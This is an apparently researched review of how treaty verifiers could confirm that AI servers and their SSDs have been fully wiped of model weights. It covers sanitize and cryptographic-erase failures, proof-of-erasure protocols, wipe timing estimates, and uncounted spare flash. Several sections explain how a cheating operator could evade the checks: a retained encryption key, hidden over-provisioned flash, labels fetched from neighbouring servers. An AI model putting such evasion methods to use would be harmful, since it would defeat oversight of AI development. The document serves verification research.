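No public study from 2020 to 2026 appears to have repeated the 2011 procedure on NVMe or data-centre drives, and the 2011 paper by Wei and colleagues remains the usual reference. When someone on a cryptography mailing list asked for a good study of data left on SSDs, Gilmore (2024), in *Data remanence on solid state storage*, replied with that paper, calling it the "classic decade-old one". One exchange is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the apparent lack of newer work.

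Companies privately test whether drives have been erased. *How the emergence of 3D NAND affects Data Recovery and Erasure Verification* (England, 2017) describes a commercial service with two levels of testing. At the first, testers read the drive's addresses and look for a known pattern. At the second, they remove the flash chips and examine them directly.

*A Certification Program for Sanitizing SSDs* (Suhler, 2018) explains how SSD sanitization is tested. A manufacturer submits several drives with the same firmware, and the tester fills them with known data, sanitizes them and looks for any that remains. Most private tests include reading the chips. If the drives pass, the tester certifies that combination of drive and firmware.

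Suhler, then a storage architect at Micron, wanted NIST to run a public certification programme, which would carry more weight than a private company's approval. Micron, Toshiba and two data-recovery companies supported the idea, but NIST had too few staff to consider it at the time. A public programme would have given verifiers test results for named drives.

CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2024-47973* (2024), a vulnerability database entry, describes a defect in the over-provisioning of some Solidigm data-centre drives that could disclose information to an attacker. It lists seven product lines and rates the defect as medium severity. The entry shows that the spare area has caused at least one security problem in current server drives, but it does not mention erase commands, so it is not evidence that any of them failed.

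*CVE-2021-33082*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a more relevant fault in some Intel drives. Their firmware did not remove sensitive information from a resource before reusing it, which might have let someone with physical access obtain that information. The listed models, which include data-centre drives, use Optane, a type of memory that can overwrite data in place. Only two of them combine it with flash.

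*Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020), a study of cheaper devices, reports that recovery software restored 100% of the data after ordinary delete commands in Windows and Linux. The study did not test sanitize commands.

*In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2025) examined 614 USB drives sold as new and found earlier users' data on 75 of them. Most of the drives cost between 2 and 4 dollars each, direct from Chinese suppliers. Someone had probably salvaged the flash chips from discarded electronics and put them in new cases without clearing them.

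A larger study by the same group, *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence* (Schneider, Fukami and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem is confined to the cheapest products. It found old data on 76 of 1,211 low-cost USB drives and on none of 435 expensive ones, so the true rate for expensive drives is probably below 0.7%. That is mildly reassuring for a verifier who has to replace a cluster's drives with new ones, although the study covered only USB drives and nobody had tried to deceive an inspector.

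Surveys of second-hand drives have the same limitation. Buddhanoy cites a report by Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, in which 42% of used SSDs bought on eBay contained recoverable data despite their sellers' assurances. Such surveys show that many sellers do not clear their drives properly, but not whether a sanitize command would have worked.

### Whether erased cells are really empty

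All these tests look for data that a chip returns in an ordinary read. A flash cell stores data as electric charge, and erasing the cell may not remove every trace of its previous state.

Micron acknowledges that researchers have detected stray electrons in erased cells, but argues that nobody can use them to recover data, because a block erase brings every cell to the same voltage, whatever it held before. Buddhanoy's experiments contradict this for at least some chips. In a dissertation, Buddhanoy reports recovering data from 3D flash after a block erase, and describes this as the first experimental evidence that a block erase alone is not secure on such chips.

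The finding matters because a block erase is the strongest method that leaves a drive usable. But the experiments used individual chips that Buddhanoy had artificially aged, not complete drives. The chips stored one or two bits per cell, while data-centre drives now commonly store three or more. Recovering a recognizable picture is also easier than recovering model weights, which might require terabytes of data with few errors. A prover would also have to take drives out of service and dismantle them, which a verifier could detect with cameras.

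For now, this is a stronger reason for a hospital to shred its old drives than for a verifier to reject block erase. Even one readable record is a problem for the hospital, which may never see the drive again. The verifier is looking for large amounts of data and can watch the site.

Scrubbing, or filling old pages with 0s, can also fail to remove data. In *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage*, Hasan and Ray (2020) recovered some or all of the data from scrubbed chips. Buddhanoy also found that scrubbing a page in 3D flash can disturb valid data nearby, and proposed a gentler version to limit the damage.

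### Failures of self-encrypting drives

Cryptographic erase depends on the drive managing its keys properly. Wei and colleagues thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that all manufacturers would handle keys correctly, since some had made mistakes in the simpler erase commands. One of their drives completed a cryptographic erase in under a second, but taking it apart could not show whether the key was gone.

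Meijer and van Gastel supported this concern in *Self-encrypting deception*. They analysed the firmware of drives from three manufacturers that together made about 60% of the SSDs sold between 2014 and 2018. They mainly wanted to know whether encryption would protect the data on a stolen drive that was switched off and locked with a password.

On many models it did not. Some drives had no cryptographic link between the password and the key that encrypted the data, so everything needed to decrypt the data was already on the drive. Meijer and van Gastel rated five of the nine models in their summary as compromised and one as probably compromised. For two more, the result depended on the circumstances. The only NVMe drive, Samsung's 950 PRO, was probably safe.

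The manufacturers confirmed the problems and responded in different ways. TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* describes the early responses from Crucial and Samsung, and Western Digital's *Multiple vulnerabilities in SanDisk X600 SATA SED SSD* (2019) announces a later fix.

| Drives | Rating by Meijer and van Gastel | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|
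| Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300 | Compromised | Released new firmware |
| Samsung T3 and T5 | Compromised | Released new firmware |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Depends on the circumstances | Advised owners to use software encryption |
| SanDisk X600 | Probably compromised | Released new firmware |

Seagate, whose drives were not in the study, told the vulnerability coordinator CERT/CC that its self-encrypting drives were not affected because they had certified protections. Microsoft's BitLocker made the problem worse by relying on a drive's built-in encryption, when available, instead of its own. Microsoft began to change this default after the study came out.

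Cryptographic erase may still have worked on the drives with these password failures, because once a drive destroys every copy of its data key, it no longer matters how badly a password protected that key. The finding about wear levelling is more serious for erasure, because when a drive replaces a key or stores it in a new form, it may write the new version to a different part of the flash and leave the old one behind.

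Western Digital confirmed that this could happen in its products. Its *Multiple vulnerabilities in SanDisk X300, X300s, and X400 SATA SED SSD devices* (2019) warns that wear levelling may leave encryption keys on the drive "after their intended erasure". The company offered no new firmware for this fault and advised owners to use software encryption.

Meijer and van Gastel blamed much of the problem on the standards. TCG Opal, the main standard for self-encrypting drives, requires many features but gives little guidance on managing keys securely, and the TCG had published no reference design. Compliance tests check only whether a drive responds correctly to commands, so a drive could pass them all and still leave an old key in its flash. They recommended simpler standards and public designs that outsiders could audit, an approach similar to the L.O.C.K. project's.

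The nine models were consumer drives, so the results may not apply to data centres. However, Intel (2020) reported that credentials were poorly protected in some of its data-centre drives, which could have exposed information to someone with physical access. It issued new firmware. No comparable public study shows how common such faults are in server drives.

### Why a missing key proves little about its owner

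A perfect cryptographic erase removes the key K from the drive and leaves only the ciphertext C. This is enough for a hospital, which knows whether it kept a copy of K.

A treaty verifier does not know whether the prover kept a copy of the encryption key. To rule this out, the verifier would have to establish that no copy exists anywhere, including any the prover made years before the inspection.

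Nothing the drive does during the erase can settle this. The verifier can update its opinion with Bayes' rule:

odds that a copy exists, after the erase = odds before × (chance of this result if a copy exists ÷ chance of this result if no copy exists)

Here, the drive reports success and its old contents now look like noise. This result is equally likely whether or not the prover has a copy, so the fraction equals 1. If the verifier thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden copy beforehand, it should still think so afterwards. By contrast, inspectors who read the chips with their own equipment would be very unlikely to find them blank if the data were still there.

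The problem is worse because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, which is enough to restore a 1 TB model whose ciphertext is still on the drive. Guards and network taps have a reasonable chance of noticing a terabyte entering a data centre, but almost no chance of noticing a key short enough to write on a slip of paper. A wipe is supposed to force the prover to bring the whole model back in, but after a cryptographic erase the prover only has to bring in the key.

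The industry has met a milder form of this difficulty. SNIA slides from 2023 discuss Key Per I/O, a feature that lets the host use a different key for each write. A company could encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the customer asked for deletion. This would solve the old problem of erasing single files on flash. But the keys are stored on a separate server, and the slides raise the question of how anyone could prove that every copy was gone.

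The drive could generate the key internally and never release it, so that the owner has no key to copy. Many drives are supposed to work this way. But the verifier would then have to trust the firmware to generate the key unpredictably and keep it secret. Meijer and van Gastel found many faults in such firmware, and under a treaty the prover may have influence over it. L.O.C.K. would reduce the amount of code the verifier has to trust, but not to zero.

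Samsung and Western Digital recommended software encryption as the remedy. It helps an honest owner but makes verification harder, because the host generates and manages the key, and the prover controls the host. Even a drive with perfect firmware could therefore store data encrypted with a key that was never on the drive and that the drive cannot destroy.

Cryptographic erase could still convince a suspicious verifier who had held part of the key from the beginning, as L.O.C.K. would allow. But the two sides would have to arrange this before the prover stored any data, so it would not help with drives that a cluster has used for years.

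### How far correct implementation helps

Manufacturers can fairly say that most of these failures were mistakes in particular products, and that the commands work when engineers implement them correctly. Wei and colleagues concluded the same about the built-in commands. The standards have also improved since 2011, and no public test has found a current data-centre drive that reports a successful sanitize but keeps the data.

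For an honest owner, this is a good argument. The owner can buy drives from a manufacturer that pays for independent tests, install the latest firmware, and combine a block erase with a cryptographic erase so that a fault in one is less likely to leave data behind. The remaining risk is small compared with that of not sanitizing the drive at all, which is a more common mistake.

The argument is weaker for a verifier, partly because a test applies only to the firmware version tested. The CIRCL entry lists six versions for Solidigm's D7-P5520 drive, and Solidigm advises customers in its *Security Center* to install the latest one. A verifier would need to repeat the test after each update or stop the operator from updating. If a cluster used only a few models, testing would use up relatively few drives, since each test consumes only a handful.

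Interpreting the tests is harder. Suhler points out that testers need the manufacturer's cooperation to read the chips properly, because controllers encode data before storing it and some blocks contain firmware that an erase should not change. Micron's drives, for example, keep copies of their firmware, health records and tables of retired blocks after a sanitize. A verifier may not want to rely on the manufacturer's help.

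The verifier must also know that the drives in the cluster run the firmware that passed. The prover has had physical access to the drives throughout, and NVD's *CVE-2024-7726* describes a weakness that would let someone with such access alter the firmware on three lines of Kioxia enterprise drives.

A verifier could take apart a random sample of drives after each wipe instead of relying on earlier tests. On drives that encrypt everything, the wipe would have to include a block erase, because inspectors could not tell old ciphertext from new.

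## Can filling be carried out on an AI server?

Nobody has published a test in which a verifier filled and checked all the memory of an AI server. Amodo Design has come closest by filling nearly all the memory of a small computer and timing the main steps on server hardware. Its figures suggest that filling a modern AI server's volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, would take less than an hour. Filling the drives could take more than a day.

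### Tests on microcontrollers

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven erasure protocols on three small Texas Instruments chips. A laptop a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The two slower chips each erased a 2 KB block and the fastest erased up to 8 KB, because erasing more risked overwriting data that the running program needed. The protocols with timed questions used 71 rounds, enough to guarantee that 90% of the block was erased.

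The table shows the total time in seconds, with the fastest hash function for each chip.

| Protocol | Share erased | 16 MHz chip, 2 KB | 25 MHz chip, 2 KB | 48 MHz chip, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fill, keyed checksum | All, no formal proof | 2.4 | 2.9 | 23.2 |
| Random fill, Karame and Li's version | All, no formal proof | 2.4 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| Random fill, timed questions | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
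| Pyramid | All | 3.2 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias's graph | 1/32 | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| Full graph, timed questions | 90% | 13.3 | 31.1 | 8.7 |
| Lighter graph, timed questions | 90% | 9.3 | 18.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was best on every chip, because the chips differed in how quickly they could communicate and compute. The two slower chips used a simple Bluetooth module, so they could receive 2 KB of random data faster than they could compute a fill. The 48 MHz chip had a more complex Bluetooth system that delayed every message, but it could compute SHA-256, a common hash function, in hardware. On that chip, the pyramid took 1.9 seconds, while every protocol that sent the whole fill took more than 23 seconds.

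The choice of hash function had a large effect too. On the 48 MHz chip, computing the full graph's fill took 2.1 seconds with SHA-256 in hardware and 60 seconds with Ascon, a function that NIST selected for small devices. A fast hash function can also take up a lot of memory that the wipe cannot reach. BLAKE3, the fastest that ran purely in software, needed about 21 KB on this chip, more than twice the size of the erased block, while SHA-256 needed about 1 KB.

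These tests measured speed, not resistance to cheating. On the 48 MHz chip, the full graph protocol took about 6.6 seconds for its 71 questions, or roughly 90 milliseconds each. Light could travel more than 13,000 km and back in that time, so a time limit that long would not rule out a distant helper.

The results also provide little evidence about how long filling would take on an AI server. The 48 MHz chip computed about 18,000 hashes per second, and Amodo measured a rate over 2,000 times higher on a server processor. But the 130 GiB of memory in Amodo's main example is 17 million times larger than 8 KB.

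### From a Raspberry Pi to a GPU server

Amodo first tried the graph protocol on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 2 GB of RAM and an attached SSD. According to samdorey, the protocol wiped more than 1,900 MB of the RAM and all of the SSD, meaning every address that software on the host can access.

An ordinary program could not have done this, because the operating system gives each program virtual addresses, maps them to physical memory, and moves data to disk when RAM runs short. A program can write more data than the RAM holds without covering every physical location, so Amodo built its wiping software into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It stripped out almost everything else, including the display drivers. The hardest part was working out which memory the system still needed. When the team got this wrong, Linux stopped the wiping program or the machine crashed.

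Amodo then timed the filling stage on a server with a 32-core AMD processor and Nvidia H200 GPUs. Some of its best-known figures are scaled up from these tests:

| Result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RAM filled on the Raspberry Pi | More than 1,900 MB of 2 GB | Measured |
| Hash rate on the server's processor | 40.9 million per second | Measured |
| Writing 1 TB to one SSD | About 95 minutes | Measured |
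| Filling 130 GiB from a single graph | About 61 hours | Calculated from the hash rate |
| Filling the volatile memory of a GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 server |
| Filling 15 TB of drives | More than 24 hours | Scaled up from one 1 TB drive |

These are corrected figures. Amodo's first wipe times were wrong because its calculation left out part of the requirement that every stored label be slow to recompute.

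The 43-minute estimate applies only roughly to a real GB200 tray, which has Nvidia's own Arm-based processors and a newer generation of GPUs. Cankaya also expects filling the volatile memory of a whole pod (a connected group of AI servers) to take tens of minutes, but cites Amodo's experiments, so this does not independently confirm the estimate. Cankaya mentions a second project that fills a machine's volatile memory and asks timed questions about it, whose results were still unpublished.

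### Computing the fill

Amodo's fill consists of 32-byte labels, and 130 GiB has room for about 4.4 billion of them. The server discards most of the labels it computes. A single graph for 130 GiB has about 9.1 trillion labels, or 2,084 for each one stored. At the measured rate, the time is

9.1 × 10^12 labels ÷ (40.9 × 10^6 hashes per second) ≈ 222,000 seconds

which is between 61 and 62 hours.

To shorten this, Amodo divides the memory into chunks and computes a smaller graph for each. A smaller graph has fewer labels to discard, but its stored labels are also quicker to recompute, and this must still take longer than the time limit. Amodo assumes a limit of one millisecond, during which a cheater could compute

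40.9 × 10^6 hashes per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900 hashes

In this type of graph, the minimum number of hashes needed to recompute a label is a power of two. Amodo chose 65,536, the smallest power of two above 40,900. Each chunk then has 65,536 stored labels and takes up 2 MiB, so filling 130 GiB takes 66,560 chunks.

The number of labels computed per stored label is roughly proportional to the square of the logarithm of the chunk size. Splitting one graph of about 2^32 stored labels into chunks of 2^16 halves the logarithm, so the work falls to about a quarter, which would reduce 61 hours to about 15. The rest of the saving comes from computing many chunks in parallel. If 40.9 million hashes per second is the rate of a single thread, 32 threads would fill 130 GiB in about half an hour.

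The safety margin is modest. A cheater who could compute consecutive hashes 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's processor would have time to recompute a missing label. The verifier therefore has to base the time limit on the fastest hardware the prover might connect, not just the processor in the server.

Amodo uses the hash function BLAKE3 for GPU memory and one based on AES encryption for RAM and drives. The functions differ so that a GPU cannot easily help a cheater recompute labels for the RAM, and the main processor cannot easily help with GPU memory. samdorey considers the AES-based function random enough for the protocol, although it is not a cryptographic hash. That claim needs further analysis, because functions of this kind normally rely on a secret key, and here the prover must know any key to compute the fill.

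The short labels are another weakness. With 32-byte labels and 130 GiB of memory, the general security bound for the graph protocol gives no guarantee against an unrestricted cheater who withholds less than roughly a fifth of the memory. Nobody has shown how to exploit this gap. Longer labels would narrow it, but the published wipe times do not account for them.

Amodo has not published timings for the questions that follow the fill, but they should not take long. Asking 10,000 questions one after another, with a limit of one millisecond each, would take at most 10 seconds. The verifier also has to compute the right answers, but only for the chunks it asks about. On hardware like Amodo's, one thread could compute a chunk in just under a second, so 32 threads could compute 10,000 chunks in about five minutes. The verifier can do this while the server is still filling its memory.

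### Sending the fill over the network

The verifier could instead send random data, as in the simplest protocols. samdorey estimates that a rack has 500 TB to fill, which would take two to three hours over a single 400 Gbps link. Amodo therefore chose to compute the fill data on the machines, where every tray can work in parallel.

For a single tray with its own link, sending the data would be faster than having the tray compute it. The link carries 50 GB per second, enough to deliver 130 GiB in about three seconds. In the 43 minutes a tray would need to compute its fill, the link could carry about 128 TB. But the verifier would need a fast connection to every tray and equipment that could produce random data at that speed.

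A slower connection might still be enough to fill GPU memory. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* assumes a link of only 0.1 GB per second between the auditor and the GPU, which would fill the 100 GB of memory on an H100 in about 17 minutes.

### Why the drives take so long

Amodo tested a 1 TB SSD with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second, which would fill it in just over four minutes. The drive kept up this speed for about 12 GiB, then slowed and fluctuated between 70 and 180 MiB per second, probably because it had used up its fast cache. It averaged 160 MiB per second over the full terabyte. At that rate, writing 15 TB would take about 25 hours.

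This estimate may be too pessimistic for an AI server. Data-centre drives usually sustain their speed better, and a server with several drives can write to them in parallel. Eight drives sharing the 15 TB equally would take about three hours, even at the speed of Amodo's drive. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* uses a round figure of 10 GB per second for disk traffic, which would cut the time to 25 minutes. That rate is 60 times the speed Amodo measured, so the estimate depends heavily on which drives the server has.

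With faster drives, computing the fill could become the bottleneck. If 32 threads need half an hour for 130 GiB, they would need more than two days for 15 TB. A GB200 tray has more processor cores than Amodo's server, and samdorey suggests using the GPUs as well. Sending random data to the server may be simpler. A 400-gigabit link could deliver 15 TB in five minutes, so the drives' write speed would again be the limit.

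Frequent wipes would also wear out the drives. Micron's PRO drives are rated for one full write a day, so a daily wipe would use up the whole allowance and leave none for the operator's own data.

### Filling everything at the same time

If a verifier wiped one drive and then the next, the prover could move old data to whichever drive was not being tested. The verifier must therefore wait until all the memory is full before querying any of it, and then query random locations across RAM, GPU memory and drives. Trays that can exchange data must be filled and tested together for the same reason. The slowest device determines how long the whole group is out of use, so GPUs that were full after 43 minutes might stay idle for a day while the drives fill.

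A time limit of one millisecond may be too short for a cheater to recompute a label, but it is long enough to fetch one from another server. Cankaya estimates that reading another machine's memory over a fast data-centre network takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds for local RAM. A cheater could therefore make hundreds of fetches within the limit.

A much tighter time limit might distinguish local RAM from a neighbouring server's, because timing noise on a carefully tuned connection can be as low as tens of nanoseconds. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this between servers. In most earlier timing tests, the timer was very close to the memory. In SAGE, for example, a protected area of the host's processor timed a GPU in the same machine. Placing a timer in every server would be expensive.

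Drives are too slow for such a tight limit to be practical. Even an SSD that Intel advertised as the world's fastest for data centres took an average of 3 microseconds to answer a small request, and fetching data from another server's RAM can be faster. The remaining options are to disconnect any memory outside the test or to fill it too.

*Notes on software based compute usage verification* proposes a different test for GPU memory, in which every answer depends on the whole fill. An H100 can read its 100 GB of memory in about 0.03 seconds, while a disk could supply only about 0.3 GB in that time. A cheater who had moved much of the fill to disk would answer late. But for each question the GPU must also generate a second string of data as long as the fill, which gives the disk more time to supply the missing data. The author has not checked whether the test would work on an H100, and is unsure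 whether it could stop a cheater from passing part of the calculation to the main processor.

These delays limit how often a verifier could order a wipe. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of a cluster's time, and a 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%, not counting the time to reload software and data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues for wipes every few minutes, so that a secretly updated model could not finish uploading over a restricted connection before the next wipe. Even wiping volatile memory alone is estimated to take far too long for that.

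### Memory that the wipe leaves out

The wiping software and the operating system need some memory while they run, which left up to about 150 MB unfilled on the Raspberry Pi. For a server, samdorey thinks a minimal version of Linux should keep this below 1 GiB, but more work is needed on the GPU drivers. A verifier cannot assume that only the operating system is using this space, and 1 GiB could store a model with about 500 million parameters at two bytes each.

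*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* bases its standard for wiping on a hidden 1 GB model. On a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, that is 0.005% of the GPU memory, so the wipe would have to cover more than 99.99%. It calls this "maybe impractical" because of uncertainty about the developer's hardware and firmware. Amodo's target of 1 GiB comes close to this standard if it applies to the whole rack, but if it applies to each tray, a rack of 18 GB200 trays would have 18 GiB left over.

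GB200 servers also make it harder to separate the operating system's memory from the rest. *Understanding GB200 Performance Impact of Memory Spillover in NUMA Mode* (Pathak, 2025) explains that, by default, these servers combine the memory of the main processors and GPUs into a single pool. Linux can place ordinary data in GPU memory and automatically move it to and from the main processors' memory. Unless wiping software turned this off or controlled it closely, labels meant for one kind of memory could end up in the other.

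The network switches between the trays also need wiping. Many have a small computer with its own RAM and flash, as well as buffers for passing traffic. samdorey lists wiping the switches as future work, and Amodo does not appear to have published a method since.

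## Can a proof of erasure account for capacity the host cannot address?

A proof of erasure cannot account for capacity the host cannot address. It limits how much old data can survive in the memory that a verifier fills, and the verifier can fill only storage that the host can address. Going by current products, this leaves out roughly 1 to 6 TB on a server with 15 TB of drives. A verifier can estimate that amount by examining the drives, but this does not erase any data stored there. How much this matters depends on whether the risk of discovery would deter the prover and how well network taps would limit what leaves the cluster.

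### What the theorem covers

Bursuc and colleagues assume in their proof that the memory has a fixed size of mw bits, which the verifier knows before the test begins. A cheater who keeps y bits of old data has only M = mw − y bits left for answering questions, and the proof puts an upper bound on the chance that M bits are enough.

Suppose the drive also has H bits that no address points to, so that it has mw + H bits in total. Even if H bits of old data remain, M can be as large as mw, which is all the space an honest device would use for the fill. With M = mw, the basic bound becomes

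chance of passing ≤ (1 − 1/m)^r + 2^(mw − mw) = (1 − 1/m)^r + 1

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. Asking more questions increases r and shrinks the first term, but the 1 remains. The tighter bound does not apply, because it requires M to be at least m + w bits smaller than mw.

A shorter time limit would not help either, because a device that has stored the whole fill can answer as quickly as an honest one.

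The proof still supports a weaker statement about such a drive. Except for the small chance that a cheater gets lucky,

old data that could survive ≤ y + H

where y is the amount that the verifier's questions could miss. The verifier can reduce y by asking more questions. For 15 TB of storage and a one in 1,000 chance of missing a cheater, about 100 questions bring y down to 1 TB, 10,000 bring it down to 10 GB, and 100,000 to 1 GB. If H is 1 TB, the limit on surviving data falls from 2 TB to 1.01 TB and then to 1.001 TB. Beyond the first few thousand questions, the verifier gains almost nothing.

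The formal definitions of erasure have the same limit. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* defines erasure as a moment when the prover's memory holds the same data as the verifier's, and that data is as large as the prover's "writable memory". On a simple microcontroller, one program can write to all the memory that matters. On a flash drive, the host can write only to numbered addresses, while the controller can also write to spare blocks. Filling the drive through the host therefore meets the definition for the host's writable memory but not for the controller's.

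Cankaya states that a verifier can use timed questions to show that a device in an AI cluster has no free memory if the verifier knows the device's capacity and the data fills the device completely.

H is an upper limit, and less old data may survive in practice. When Wei and colleagues overwrote whole drives, two passes usually cleared the spare flash too. A verifier could reasonably expect the same of a drive with ordinary firmware. But this assumes the controller behaves normally, and the main attraction of a proof of erasure was that the verifier did not have to trust it.

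### How much storage is left out

The drives that Wei and colleagues opened had 6 to 25% more flash than advertised. For the 15 TB of storage that samdorey assumes in a GB200 system, that gives

15 TB × 0.06 = 0.9 TB

15 TB × 0.25 = 3.75 TB

These percentages come from drives sold in or before 2011, and nobody appears to have published a newer measurement made by opening drives. The best current figures come from manufacturers' product ranges. Kingston lists physical and user capacities, and the estimate described earlier uses the sizes of Micron's 9550 drives.

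| Basis | Extra flash | Uncounted on 15 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Drives opened in 2011 | 6–25% | 0.9–3.75 TB |
| Kingston, most read-heavy drives | 7% | 1.05 TB |
| Kingston, one larger read-heavy drive | 14% | 2.1 TB |
| Kingston, drives for heavier writing | 28% | 4.2 TB |
| Micron PRO, estimated | 7–15% | 1.0–2.2 TB |
| Micron MAX, estimated | 28–37% | 4.2–5.6 TB |

Each Micron range depends on whether the flash comes in decimal or binary units. The newer figures are slightly higher than the 2011 ones, so relying on the older measurements does not overstate the problem.

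An operator can also set aside more flash than the manufacturer did. According to SNIA, adding spare flash keeps reducing the controller's extra copying until the spare area is as large as the user's, at which point almost none remains. An operator could therefore have an ordinary engineering reason to make only half of a drive's flash addressable. A drive with 15 TB of visible storage would then have another 15 TB that no fill could reach. A verifier could notice that the drive reports less capacity than is normal for its model, and require the operator to restore the full amount before the wipe.

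Drives also contain hidden memory other than flash. In their talk *Optimizing SSD use for power and endurance*, Micron engineers Ratnam and Constantine (2025) explain that most data-centre drives keep the address map in DRAM, fast memory that needs power. If the map uses 4 bytes for every 4 KB of storage, a 15 TB drive needs about 15 GB of DRAM for it. This memory is a smaller problem for a verifier than hidden flash, because cutting the power for long enough clears it.

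The amount of uncounted flash grows with the size of the cluster. If each of the 18 trays in a GB200 rack had 15 TB of drives, the rack would have between 16 and 101 TB of uncounted flash.

Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.9 TB, is more than 800 times the remainder of under 1 GiB that Amodo expects. samdorey attributes that remainder to the operating system, drivers and keys, and does not mention spare flash, so the estimate almost certainly leaves it out. The proposed remedy, a smaller version of Linux, would free memory that software occupies but would not let the host address any more of the drive.

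### How this compares with the size of a model

An AI model's weights take up roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used for each. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish the parameter counts, so these models' sizes are easy to compare with the uncounted flash.

| Model | Parameters | At 1 byte each | At 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 13 GB | 26 GB |
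| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 30 GB | 60 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 GB | 810 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 1.3 TB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 2 TB |

At one byte per parameter, every model in the table except Kimi K2 is smaller than the lowest estimate, 0.9 TB. Even at two bytes, all of them are smaller than the estimates for drives with at least 28% extra flash. Cankaya and colleagues use a 1 TB model as the reference size in estimating what could leave a cluster, and 1 TB is at the bottom of the range for current drives.

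A half-trained model needs more room because the training software also stores running averages for each parameter. A common arrangement takes 14 bytes per parameter, so 0.9 TB corresponds to a model with 64 billion parameters and 5.6 TB to one with 400 billion. The hidden flash in a single server is therefore too small for a frontier-scale training run, but the 16 TB in a rack is enough, since it corresponds to more than a trillion parameters.

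### Estimating the hidden capacity from outside

If a verifier could show that H was small, the theorem's limit would become useful again. The obvious sources of evidence are the manufacturer's documents, the chips on the drive's circuit board, and the contents of drives that inspectors take apart.

Datasheets are the cheapest source and cover every drive of a given model. But they normally list the advertised capacity, not the amount of flash, which is why the Micron estimates above are so uncertain. An agreement could require manufacturers to disclose the missing number, but the verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer, which might be in the prover's country and colluding with its government. Datasheets also can't show whether a particular drive matches its model's description or how its owner has divided the flash.

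Inspectors could instead open a drive's case and count the flash packages, the black plastic blocks on the circuit board. This need not damage the drive, but it gives only a rough estimate of its capacity. Ratnam and Constantine list three reasons why drive capacities are growing: each chip stores about 30% more every year, manufacturers stack more chips inside each package, and they put more packages in each drive. Inspectors can count the packages by eye, but they can't see how many chips are inside or how much each chip stores. Two packages that look identical could contain 8 and 16 chips. If the chips in the second package were also three years newer, each could store about 2.2 times as much, giving that package more than four times the capacity of the first.

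The part numbers printed on the packages would help narrow down their capacity if the verifier trusted them. X-rays can show how many chips a package contains, but not how much each chip stores. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues on ways to check that a chip is what it should be. The survey, which covers threats including the substitution of chips inside a package, found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

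A verifier who trusts none of the markings could assume that all the silicon in a drive uses the densest flash available. This would give a safe but very loose upper limit on the drive's capacity. If a 15 TB drive contained 16 TB of three-year-old flash, the same area of silicon at current density could hold about 35 TB. The verifier could then conclude only that the hidden capacity was below about 20 TB.

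Taking the drive apart and reading its chips through their pins gives a much better measurement. Wei and colleagues showed in 2011 that this works. Encryption matters less here than in a test of erasure, because inspectors do not have to understand the flash's contents to measure its capacity. They still have to assume that the chips report all their storage, and a thorough inspection destroys the drive.

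### What a random sample can show

Since inspectors cannot take every drive apart, they would have to choose some at random. The first few of each model would show how much hidden flash that model normally has. The rest would test whether the other drives match. If a share p of the drives has been altered, and inspectors open n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered drive is

1 − (1 − p)^n

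If all n sampled drives are normal, the verifier can set an upper limit on p, the share of altered drives. With 300 normal drives, p is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a share of 1% would have produced at least one altered drive in the sample 95% of the time. The table applies Cankaya's figures for other sample sizes to a cluster with 10,000 drives.

| Drives opened, all normal | Altered share is below (95% confidence) | Altered drives still possible |
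|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | About 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | About 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 10 |

The formula slightly overstates the values in the last column for large samples, because inspectors never open the same drive twice. The percentages hardly depend on cluster size, which makes sampling attractive for very large sites, although 1% of a million drives is still 10,000 drives.

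Cankaya's main example is a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of those answers break the rules, the violation is spread across many answers, and a sample of a few thousand is very likely to include at least one of them. Drives are much less suited to sampling because a single drive can hold an entire model.

The formula also assumes that an inspection always detects an altered drive. If it does so with probability d, the chance of finding at least one becomes

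1 − (1 − pd)^n

If inspectors recognize only half of the altered drives they open, 300 normal results mean that the share is below about 2%, not 1%.

Finally, even a normal drive has spare flash that the host cannot address. If 10,000 drives advertise 7.68 TB each and have 7% extra, the cluster contains about 5,400 TB of this hidden flash. Opening 300 drives would confirm that figure and can show that most drives have no more hidden flash than expected. Inspectors could also check whether the opened drives run the manufacturer's firmware. To reduce H, however, the operator would have to change or remove drives.

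### The case for worrying about the remainder

Cankaya lists possible evasion through non-erasable flash as an open research question and does not estimate how serious it is. Cankaya also leaves open whether defeating a slowdown in AI development would take several covert training runs, how large they would have to be, and how the answer changes for running finished models. Without a threshold for how much secret computing matters, a verifier cannot judge whether 1 TB of uncounted storage is tolerable.

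The hidden flash in one server has about enough capacity to store a large model, which is some reason for concern. The argument for wipes depends on their leaving no room for a model, and the theorem cannot guarantee this for an ordinary SSD.

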